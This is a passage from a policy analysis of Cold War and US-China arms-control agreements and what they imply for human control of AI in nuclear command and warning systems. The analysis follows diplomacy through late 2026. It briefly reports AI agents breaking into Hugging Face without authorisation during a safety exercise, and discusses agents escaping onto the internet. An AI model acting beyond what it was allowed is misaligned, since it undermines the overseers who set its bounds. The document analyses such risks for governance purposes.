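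Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess. Su and colleagues suggest something similar, citing the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a model. Two states could, for example, promise not to interfere with each other's warning satellites or feed false data into each other's warning networks. The victim might notice a breach without seeing the attacker's code, although it might struggle to prove who was responsible.

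Such a promise would reduce one cause of false alarms, but it would not require an officer to check the sensor reports. It would also allow a response only after a breach. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the damage may already be done by then, and in nuclear warning, that damage could be a launch.

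## How earlier agreements moved from principle to practice

Su and colleagues suggest the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model for rules on AI. It was one of several texts from the Moscow summit of May 1972, along with the Basic Principles of Relations, which was as general as any pledge to keep humans in control. A war in the Middle East tested both agreements less than a year and a half later.

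Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles on 29 May. In the American Presidency Project's copy, *Basic Principles of Relations*, the two countries promise to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and agree that seeking "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense is inconsistent with this aim. None of the 12 articles defines a confrontation or an advantage. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union drafted the declaration, the United States accepted it almost unchanged, and the wording obscured the two countries' conflicting interests.

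The naval agreement, signed four days earlier, dealt with a much smaller problem. During the 1960s American and Soviet ships had bumped each other, and aircraft had made threatening passes over ships. The summaries by the Federation of American Scientists and by Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, list the main duties:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and do not hinder formations or carriers that are launching aircraft.
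- Ships and aircraft do not simulate attacks on the other side.
- Ships in sight of one another use agreed signals.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review them.

Some of these duties are inexact. The duty to stay "well clear," for example, sets no minimum distance. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the Americans resisted, and the agreement left the question to a committee, which never set any. In Kaplow's terms, "well clear" is a standard, and the officers at the yearly review applied it in place of a court. The officers could also add detail, and the two navies created a special set of ship-to-ship signals during the agreement's first year.

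### The test of October 1973

Moscow learned on 4 October 1973 that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel two days later. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004) reconstructs what followed from Russian memoirs and the private journal of a Soviet staff officer. Brezhnev told Egyptian president Anwar Sadat that the decision to fight was for the Arabs alone, and asked only that Soviet civilians be able to leave. Brezhnev did not start urgent talks with Washington. The Soviet Union began resupplying Egypt and Syria on 9 October, and the United States began an airlift to Israel on 13 October. Each could call the other's deliveries an attempt to gain unilateral advantage, and the Basic Principles gave no way to decide who was right.

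On 24 October, with Israeli troops still advancing after a UN ceasefire, Brezhnev sent Nixon the letter published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). He proposed that both countries send troops to Egypt and warned that he might otherwise act alone. He appealed to an understanding that they would "act jointly", but cited neither the Basic Principles nor the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which the two leaders had signed four months earlier and which called for urgent consultations if there was a risk of nuclear conflict. Nixon recalled in his memoirs that "words were not making our point". The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, two steps above the normal peacetime level.

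The record of those days does not show that either leader changed a decision because of the principles. A defender of the principles could cite weaker evidence: the leaders kept in touch, and the Soviet Union accepted a UN force without superpower troops the next day. But one of their channels, the hotline that Brezhnev used to protest against Israeli ceasefire violations, had existed since 1963, before the principles.

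On 19 October Admiral Daniel Murphy, who commanded the American fleet in the Mediterranean, asked his Soviet counterpart to follow the Incidents at Sea Agreement by not aiming guns and missiles at American ships. The State Department also complained to Moscow. Soviet officers thought American aircraft were breaking the agreement just as badly, but their naval staff ordered the Soviet squadron to comply more closely.

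The improvement did not last. On 26 October, after the fighting on land had stopped, Soviet ships began practising attacks using the American carriers as targets, which the agreement forbids. The Soviet squadron peaked at 96 vessels on 31 October, compared with 60 American ships, and could have fired 88 anti-ship missiles in a first salvo. Tension was easing by then because Washington had allowed the carriers to leave an area south of Crete, where it had kept them as a political signal and they had been easy targets.

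Pedrozo writes that the navies had no serious incidents during the war, thanks in part to the agreement. Goldstein and Zhukov call the last days of October the most dangerous stage of the crisis at sea. Both accounts can be right if "serious" means a collision or an exchange of fire. The agreement allowed Murphy to make a precise complaint and Moscow to issue a precise order, but it did not restrain a squadron that was deliberately threatening the carriers.

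### What the incident counts show

Pedrozo reports the clearest published figure, that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. The figure is second-hand, from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. The naval historian David Winkler gives a different count. According to Bogart (2018), in *Book Review Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's history lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 across American encounters with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The history runs to 2016, so this is only about seven a year. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 within eight years, so either the two counts use different definitions or Winkler's list is far from complete.

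The number of incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. In April 1980, Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations in 16 days against a single American ship, the *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. A tally of collisions would omit these cases and the mock attacks of October 1973.

Neither incident count includes the number of encounters, so the counts alone don't show whether the risk per encounter fell. If 100 incidents came from 1,000 encounters and the next 40 came from 400, the risk was 10% both times. If there were 1,000 encounters in both periods, the risk fell from 10% to 4%. Encounters may even have increased, because the Soviet navy was growing, and in that case the counts could understate the improvement. But governments tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, so incidents might have declined somewhat even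 without an agreement.

Most of the testimony also comes from the US Navy and its historians, but it agrees that incidents declined. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop in the first decade, and in 1985 John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. A real decline is likely, but nobody has shown how much of it the agreement caused.

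### How the yearly review survived bad years

The evidence for the review is stronger than the evidence for the totals, because participants described specific changes. The first meeting led to a protocol in May 1973 that banned the Americans and Soviets from simulating attacks on each other's non-military ships. Ten years later Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

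The review talks were private. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute mentions a special stamp for review papers, "For US-USSR Eyes Only". It also quotes an American diplomat who saw a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the agreement and promise to punish him, which would have been much harder in front of reporters. It probably also helped that people who knew the work led both delegations. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to its management by naval officers rather than by career diplomats alone.

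The review nearly lapsed in 1980. Soviet troops had just invaded Afghanistan, and after the *Harlan County* incidents the head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement because the Soviets might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and demand a new negotiation, and because the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

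In 1985 the United States delayed the annual Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) meeting with the Soviet Union by six months after the killing of a US Army major in East Germany, but did hold it. The US and Russian navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the US Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Eleven other NATO members have signed similar agreements with Moscow.

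Naval officers could not settle every dispute under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, because it applied only to the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as territorial. The two governments disagreed about the right of passage through those waters, and settled the question the following year by publishing a joint interpretation of the relevant law.

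### From accident notices to launch notices

The nuclear agreements developed more slowly. In September 1971, eight months before the Moscow summit, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Four of its articles are relevant here:

- Article 1 commits each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary".
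- Article 2 requires immediate notice of an unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.
- Article 3 requires immediate notice if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if someone seems to be interfering with those systems, when this could create a risk of war.
- Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that go beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other.

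The two sides were to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline. It suited emergency messages between leaders better than routine notices of test launches, which need a channel that staff can use every week.

Under the September 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the United States and the Soviet Union each set up a permanently staffed office, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence, with direct links for sending text and images. War on the Rocks (2026) traces the centres back to the hotline, but they also drew on the 1971 agreement. The 1987 protocol took its list of messages from Article 4 of that agreement and from the notice requirement in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, so the negotiators did not have to agree again on which kinds of launch deserved a warning. John Warner, one of the senators who had campaigned for the centres,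 had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres gave the United States and the Soviet Union a channel for further commitments. In May 1988 the two countries agreed to use the centres to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The 1971 agreement had not covered missiles that stayed over the launching country's territory. Staff can check whether a notice is complete, and the other side's satellites can detect a launch made without one. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send these notices.

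Article 1 of the 1971 US-Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement, the part most like today's pledges of human control, let each state judge its own safeguards. No later agreement between the two countries appears to have specified what those safeguards should be. Article 3 is closer to the problem of AI in warning systems, because it already covers some false alarms, whatever software causes them. But it may have had little effect on practice. After NORAD's systems falsely indicated a missile attack in November 1979, Brezhnev wrote to President Carter in alarm, which suggests that any explanation he had received had not satisfied him.

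Launch notices also have to reach the crews who monitor for missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway and took it for a possible missile, and the warning went as far as President Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the crews. The 1988 agreement did not cover Norwegian rockets, but the same failure could happen under any notification rule.

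### The 1994 pledge on targeting

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their long-range missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. On the American side, at least, engineers and crews carried this out by removing the target data from the newer missiles. The older Minuteman III needed some target in its computer, so crews set it to a point in the open ocean.

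The change had a small but real benefit. If a fault or a rogue crew had launched an American missile with its everyday settings, the missile should have landed in the sea. The outcome for Russian missiles was less certain, and some Western analysts believed that a Russian missile launched without a target would revert to its wartime target.

Crews could restore the old targets within seconds or minutes, depending on the missile. In Blair's timetable the president has about seven minutes to decide, so retargeting would hardly have delayed an order. The pledge therefore did nothing about the main danger, a deliberate launch in response to a false warning.

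Neither side could check whether the other had complied. A missile aimed at the ocean looks exactly like one aimed at a city, and its silo, crew and communications are the same. An inspector who saw the right coordinates on a screen would know only where the missile was aimed at that moment. The agreement provided for no inspections, and no public record shows that the two governments tried to devise any. Britain exchanged a similar pledge with Russia in 1994, and the United States did so with China in 1998, but neither pledge was any more exact.

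A pledge to switch off an AI model in a warning centre would have the same weakness.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese defence departments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. The U.S. Naval Institute article explains that the Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations but borrowed many of the 1972 provisions, including yearly confidential talks, though not the special signals.

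On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, said Chinese officials did not answer his calls in the first hours. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) finds that the 1998 agreement appears to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the incident.

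The rules became much more exact in 2014. In April, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao reaffirmed their commitment to a common code of signals. In November, the two defence ministers signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. Its detailed rules for ships included avoiding mock attacks with guns or fire-control radar. Rules for encounters between aircraft followed ten months later. The 1998 agreement had failed its first test, but it still helped to produce these more precise rules because the memorandum relied on the forum that agreement had created.

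Dangerous encounters continued. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported far fewer after Biden and Xi met that November. These are one side's counts, and the Pentagon had a political reason to publish them. But the rules were the same before and after the summit, which suggests that instructions from Beijing affected pilots' behaviour more than the rules did. The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes an American admiral, Samuel Paparo, who believed Chinese forces had orders to be more aggressive.

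The two governments also disagree about what they are regulating. The United States wants safe encounters in waters where it believes any navy may operate. China wants foreign military ships and aircraft to stop gathering intelligence within 200 miles of its coast. If China sees the risk of collision as a way to push them out, reducing that risk would weaken its leverage. China would then gain from a breach, so *T*, which represents that gain in Coe and Vaynman's formula, would be positive. Washington and Moscow could publish a common reading of the law on passage in 1989 because both wanted their fleets to move freely. Pedrozo considers the American and Chinese readings irreconcilable.

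Pedrozo also objects that a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige by treating it as an equal, but the force figures behind this objection, from around 2010, are badly out of date. A better objection is that much of the harassment comes from vessels outside the navy. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels confronted the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, and by Pedrozo's account only one belonged to the navy. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound the other four.

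Politics has disrupted telephone links in a similar way. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Pentagon said that China declined the call, and Beijing replied that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one. China had also suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Either government could likewise suspend or refuse to use a new line, such as the channel for AI incidents that they announced in September 2026.

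### What the working agreements had in common

Four conditions recur in the agreements that changed what people did. The table gives a judgement on each case.

| Agreement | Professional counterparts | Conduct the other side can observe | Regular review | Shared fear of accidents | Effect on practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Principles, 1972 | None named | Hardly any | None | Fear of nuclear war in general | None visible in October 1973 |
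| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Naval officers | Manoeuvres and signals | Yearly | Strong | Clear, but weak against deliberate threats |
| Launch notices, 1987–88 | Staff of the two centres | Launches | Yearly | Strong | Clear and lasting |
| Targeting pledge, 1994 | None | Nothing | None | Present | Real on the American side, but easy to reverse |
| US–China agreements, 1998 and 2014 | Military officers | Manoeuvres and signals | Yearly, with interruptions | Weaker in Beijing | Limited |

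The Chinese case is the most instructive because it has most of the conditions in some form. Officers met, each side could see what the other's ships did, and the rules were at least as detailed as those of 1972. But the two sides do not seem equally keen to avoid accidents. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, American and Soviet leaders recognised that an unexpected clash between heavily armed ships could lead to a global war. Some Chinese officials, by contrast, have compared safety rules to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed.

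The targeting pledge was supported by the shared fear and little else. It could take effect without a review because crews can change a targeting setting in a day. But neither government could learn whether the other had changed the setting back, because there was nothing to observe and no one to ask.

Five cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary, especially as four involve the same two countries. The conditions also affect each other. A yearly meeting is easier to hold when officers have visible incidents to discuss, and admitting a mistake may be easier when both sides fear the consequences.

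An agreement on human control over AI in nuclear command would have some of these advantages but not others. Both sides probably fear a false alarm. Warning officers and software engineers could in principle meet their counterparts, as naval officers do, although they work in much greater secrecy. But a rival cannot observe most of the conduct that the agreement would cover. The two sides would have more to discuss about an incident that both could notice, such as a sudden rise in alert after a false warning, than about the design of the software.

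### Did the principles cause the rules?

The dates are strong evidence that a general principle does not have to come first. The United States proposed naval talks in March 1968 in response to incidents at sea, over four years before the Basic Principles. The hotline also followed a crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, and needed no declaration about general relations. An Air University review of Winkler's history similarly concludes that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it.

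On this view, danger produces the rules, and a declaration signed around the same time adds nothing. This explains the naval agreement well but its delay less well. The danger was plain in May 1968, when a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after close passes over an American carrier, yet Moscow did not accept the American proposal until November 1970. By then the two governments had been discussing limits on strategic weapons for a year. Better relations may have made both the naval rules and the Basic Principles possible, in which case neither text caused the other.

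The Moscow summit helped. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American naval delegation, expected an agreement once Nixon had accepted the invitation, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". Such a deadline can push officials to finish a text, but only if they have already started one, and by then the navies had been negotiating for months.

A rule's later date or its mention of a principle is not enough to show that the principle led to it. The immediate result of the Basic Principles was two more general texts, both from June 1973. These were the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, available on the site of the Federation of American Scientists, and the negotiating principles for limiting strategic weapons, in the United Nations treaty series. Both state that they proceed from the Basic Principles. The negotiating principles set the goal of a permanent treaty in 1974,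 but Brezhnev and Carter did not sign one until 1979, and the US Senate never approved it.

Launch notices are a stronger example of principle becoming practice, because the later agreements used specific parts of the earlier ones. The 1987 protocol took its list of messages from existing articles, and the 1988 agreement used the channel the protocol had created. But the relevant article of the 1971 agreement already imposed a limited technical duty to notify the other side before certain missile launches. This history is evidence that modest rules can develop into better ones, but only weak evidence that a sentence about human control will lead to rules for warning software.

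Support from leaders can still matter after the rules exist. The 1972 naval agreement was a commitment between governments, and Cifrino argued in 1980 that missing a single review would put the whole agreement at risk. The American and Chinese accords are between defence ministries. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that such accords carry less weight in the Chinese system and that Beijing has found them easier to interrupt, and it recommends an agreement between governments. This would not remove the dispute over the waters near China, but it might discourage either side from cancelling the next meeting.

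## What has followed from the 2024 US–China statement

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since then the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The published wording of those agreements does not mention nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The table traces the statement's implementation as far as public documents allow.

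| Link in the chain | Between the two governments | Inside the United States | Inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Talks on AI in general; none found for NC3 | Human-control policy that predates Lima | General policy on weapons; no public mandate for NC3 |
| Definition | None agreed; unofficial glossaries only | "In the loop" defined for weapons, not for warning | None public |
| Channel | Agreed in September 2026; no published operating rules | Responsibility spread over several agencies | Foreign Ministry's arms control department covers AI |
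| National directive | Does not apply | A 2024 framework of uncertain standing; a policy statement in law | None public |
| Design requirement | None | General rules for nuclear software that do not name AI | None public |
| Procedure | None | Launch procedures that require human acts; none public for AI in warning | None public |

### From Lima to the September summit

Both governments put the Lima statement in writing. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the American wording, but that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, probably without discussing nuclear decisions. Their separate talks on nuclear arms had stalled.

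The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration in January 2025, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, as did the State Department post whose acting holder had helped lead the American delegation. When Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, Xi proposed cooperation on several issues, including AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases. It was unclear how the White House had responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The two countries apparently held no official talks on AI in 2025.

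US–China diplomacy on AI picked up in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* describes informal contacts before the formal talks, including a meeting between the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 gathering in North Carolina. The talks planned for September would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

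The officials in charge had changed as well. In Geneva, a senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's envoy had led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's North America department had led the Chinese side. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed a mechanism there for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent and He also manage the trade relationship and have direct access to their leaders, which probably helped. Neither runs a warning centre or certifies nuclear software, so an agreement on NC3 would need to involve other officials.

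### Two texts for one agreement

Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had closed without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing both the dialogue and the incident channel. China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages, which compare as follows.

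| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
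| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| NC3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two passages match in substance. The difference in names should not matter, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but it could matter later because specialists use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. For example, if a small AI program mistook sunlight for a missile, an official who wanted to avoid reporting the error could argue that the program was not "SI".

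The two governments' published accounts differ more on human control. In the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, quoted by War on the Rocks, AI "must be kept under human control". The American passage on the dialogue contains no such phrase. Xi used similar language in public at the White House, while Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's phrase covers all AI, including warning software, but sets no more conditions than the Lima sentence did.

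At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Chinese readout described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The readout gave few details, and the CBS account does not connect the memorandum with AI. But the memorandum may be more useful for NC3 than the dialogue, because military officers would be the first to know of a strange signal in a warning network and would need a line to their counterparts whether or not AI had caused the signal.

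### What would count as an incident

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would tell the other. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested possible answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that if an incident affected nuclear command, both leaders should be told quickly.

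Triolo set out the steps that would have to come first. Each government would need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff would have to run the line. Such a system would detect a commercial agent that escaped onto the internet. It would miss most failures inside NC3, because those would happen on military networks and companies might never hear of them, so the armed forces would need their own reporting duty.

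A case from spring 2026 shows how awkward that duty could be. According to War on the Rocks, AI produced a false piece of intelligence while American forces were operating against Iran, and the error almost led to war with China. The article gives no details, so it is hard to judge how close the two countries came to war. If the account is right, an AI error inside one government endangered both countries without any agent breaking into anything. To report the error, Washington would have had to admit to Beijing that its intelligence was wrong and that it had been considering acting on it.

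A workable trigger for NC3 could be narrower. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents already required notice of apparent interference with warning systems when this could create a risk of war. A US–China version might require each side to report within an hour if one of its AI systems had entered, or sent data into, a network that the other uses for missile warning. Officials could check afterwards whether a notice had arrived in time. Each side would first have to tell the other, at least in general terms, which networks to stay out of, and militaries are reluctant to share that kind of information.

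An existing channel can also take on new subjects later. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and Russia extended their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to cover incidents involving information technology in 2013, 26 years after agreeing to create them. A US–China channel could be extended in the same way, provided it is in regular use by then. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with regular meetings and a narrow scope, and use the US–China maritime talks of 1998 as one of their models. Beijing has suspended those talks over Taiwan, which shows that political disputes can interrupt even a standing body.

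### November: a speech and a summit

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. As quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the aim was to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

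An exchange of test practices would be the first technical work to come out of this process. The reported remarks mention neither nuclear weapons nor NC3, and Bessent's wording about releases points to commercial models, since militaries do not publicly release programs that classify missile plumes. Some test methods could still carry over to military use. A test of whether a language model's advice becomes more extreme under a deadline would be as useful to a military staff as to a company.

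It is also unclear how much Trump would let his officials share. According to CBS News, he told reporters at the end of the September summit that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". He may have meant only the models. The United States could describe how it looks for failures without sharing the model or the results, but after that remark officials might prefer to share as little as possible.

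Nine days after Bessent's speech, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent afterwards described an agreement on military AI, which is still known only from his account. Lawder and Chiacu report that he told CNBC no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The limit to major operations is new and important. The agreement would not cover assessing a missile warning, which is not an operation, and it might not cover a small cyber intrusion into a command network. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, published on 28 November, noted that the governments still had to decide which operations count and how much human participation is enough, and that neither had explained how the agreement would work.

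Chinese accounts of the same meeting are more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two sides to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but it does not report a commitment on military operations. The official Chinese readout, described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised an action plan for strategic stability and more cooperation on AI. The Diplomat observed a year earlier that several informal US–China deals had collapsed because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. An understanding that appears only in one side's interview could collapse for the same reason.

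As of early December 2026, there is no known public account of a working session of the dialogue in November, with participants, an agenda or results. There is also no published description of who would answer the incident channel or how fast.

### Sisson's and Jiang's proposals

The most specific ideas for NC3 came from outside government. Shortly before the September summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations drawing on the dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times describes four that bear on nuclear command:

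- a shared definition of "meaningful human control" (Jiang)
- a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems (Jiang)
- sole human authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure (Sisson)
- a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang)

Sisson's rule limits what a state may do to its rival's network, whereas the Lima sentence limits only how a state controls its own weapons. An attacked country might have only minutes to work out whether a program had malfunctioned or its rival had ordered the intrusion. If both sides kept the rule, the country could exclude a machine acting on its own authority, but it could not exclude a deliberate attack.

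Anyone drafting the rule would face two difficulties, the first of which is the word "initiate". In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA. People had started the exercise but had not authorised the break-in. A rule requiring only that a human begin the operation would allow an agent with a broad mission to enter a nuclear network that no human had chosen as a target. To prevent this, the human would have to approve each target, and engineers would have to build the agent so that it could not act against any other.

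The other difficulty is identifying the target. Some satellites and communication links carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, and the two countries define NC3 differently. An officer could follow the rule exactly and still approve an attack on what looked like an ordinary military network but hit part of the nuclear one. A list of protected systems would solve this, but it would also reveal their locations to a rival.

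A state can test its own compliance with the rule fairly easily. An inspector could ask to see a signed order for every operation and try to make the software act without one. A rival state would see none of this and would have to infer compliance from the absence of attacks, which is weak evidence in peacetime because most days pass without an attack anyway.

Jiang's hotline would let a government explain that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer it. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, she writes that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Such a delay would make the hotline useless during a missile alarm, because in Blair's timetable the first warheads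 explode within half an hour. The hotline could still help with a cyber intrusion that analysts take a week to trace. Giving duty officers standing permission to send a fixed message, such as "not ordered, investigating", would remove much of the delay, and the two sides could practise the procedure.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The unofficial dialogue has been ahead of the official one for some time. Its two teams had already compared glossaries by 2024. Its work helps inform official discussions, so some of it may already be in a briefing paper, but nothing in the published texts shows this.

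### American memoranda, laws and directives

The series of American policy documents is longer and began before the Lima meeting. On 24 October 2024, three weeks before he met Xi there, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, prohibited government agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The wording is that of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but the framework turned a public description of US practice into a prohibition on officials.

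The framework is a national directive, which brings it closer to a technical rule than a leaders' statement. It was still not specific enough to be one, because it did not specify which actions are critical or what a warning officer must see on the screen. For other sensitive uses, it required agencies to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions, and an auditor can check whether they did.

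In December 2024 Congress included a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 under which the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The validation clause is more specific than anything in the leaders' texts, because it covers the codes and checks by which a crew recognises a real order. But the statement refers to the execution of decisions and does not clearly cover the information on which a president bases them. It also sets no test, deadline or penalty.

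An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced it in 2023, but it did not pass in that Congress. The spending ban would have given auditors a rule to enforce, although "meaningful" would have needed a definition. The bill covered launch and did not address warning.

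These texts have different standing today. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, and three days later ordered a review of the measures taken under it. The October memorandum came out of Biden's order. The review did not itself repeal the framework's ban, but the ban can't safely be counted as in force without a public decision to keep it. The policy statement is firmer because only Congress can repeal it. The declaratory policy has also survived. The Trump administration repeated it in May 2026 in its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review. If the framework has lapsed, the United States has lost its clearest instruction to officials, though it has kept the general promise.

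There is little public evidence of work on AI at lower levels. The published rules on nuclear surety and software still do not mention it. The current version of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2023. It covers systems that select and engage targets, so it gives little guidance to designers of warning displays. Classified directives may fill some of these gaps.

Responsibility for the subject is also divided. The Straits Times notes that Washington has no single arms-control office for AI, and that the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work. The Treasury has led the talks with China since September. No one is publicly known to have the job of asking Strategic Command what a sentence agreed with Beijing requires of a particular program.

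### What is known about China

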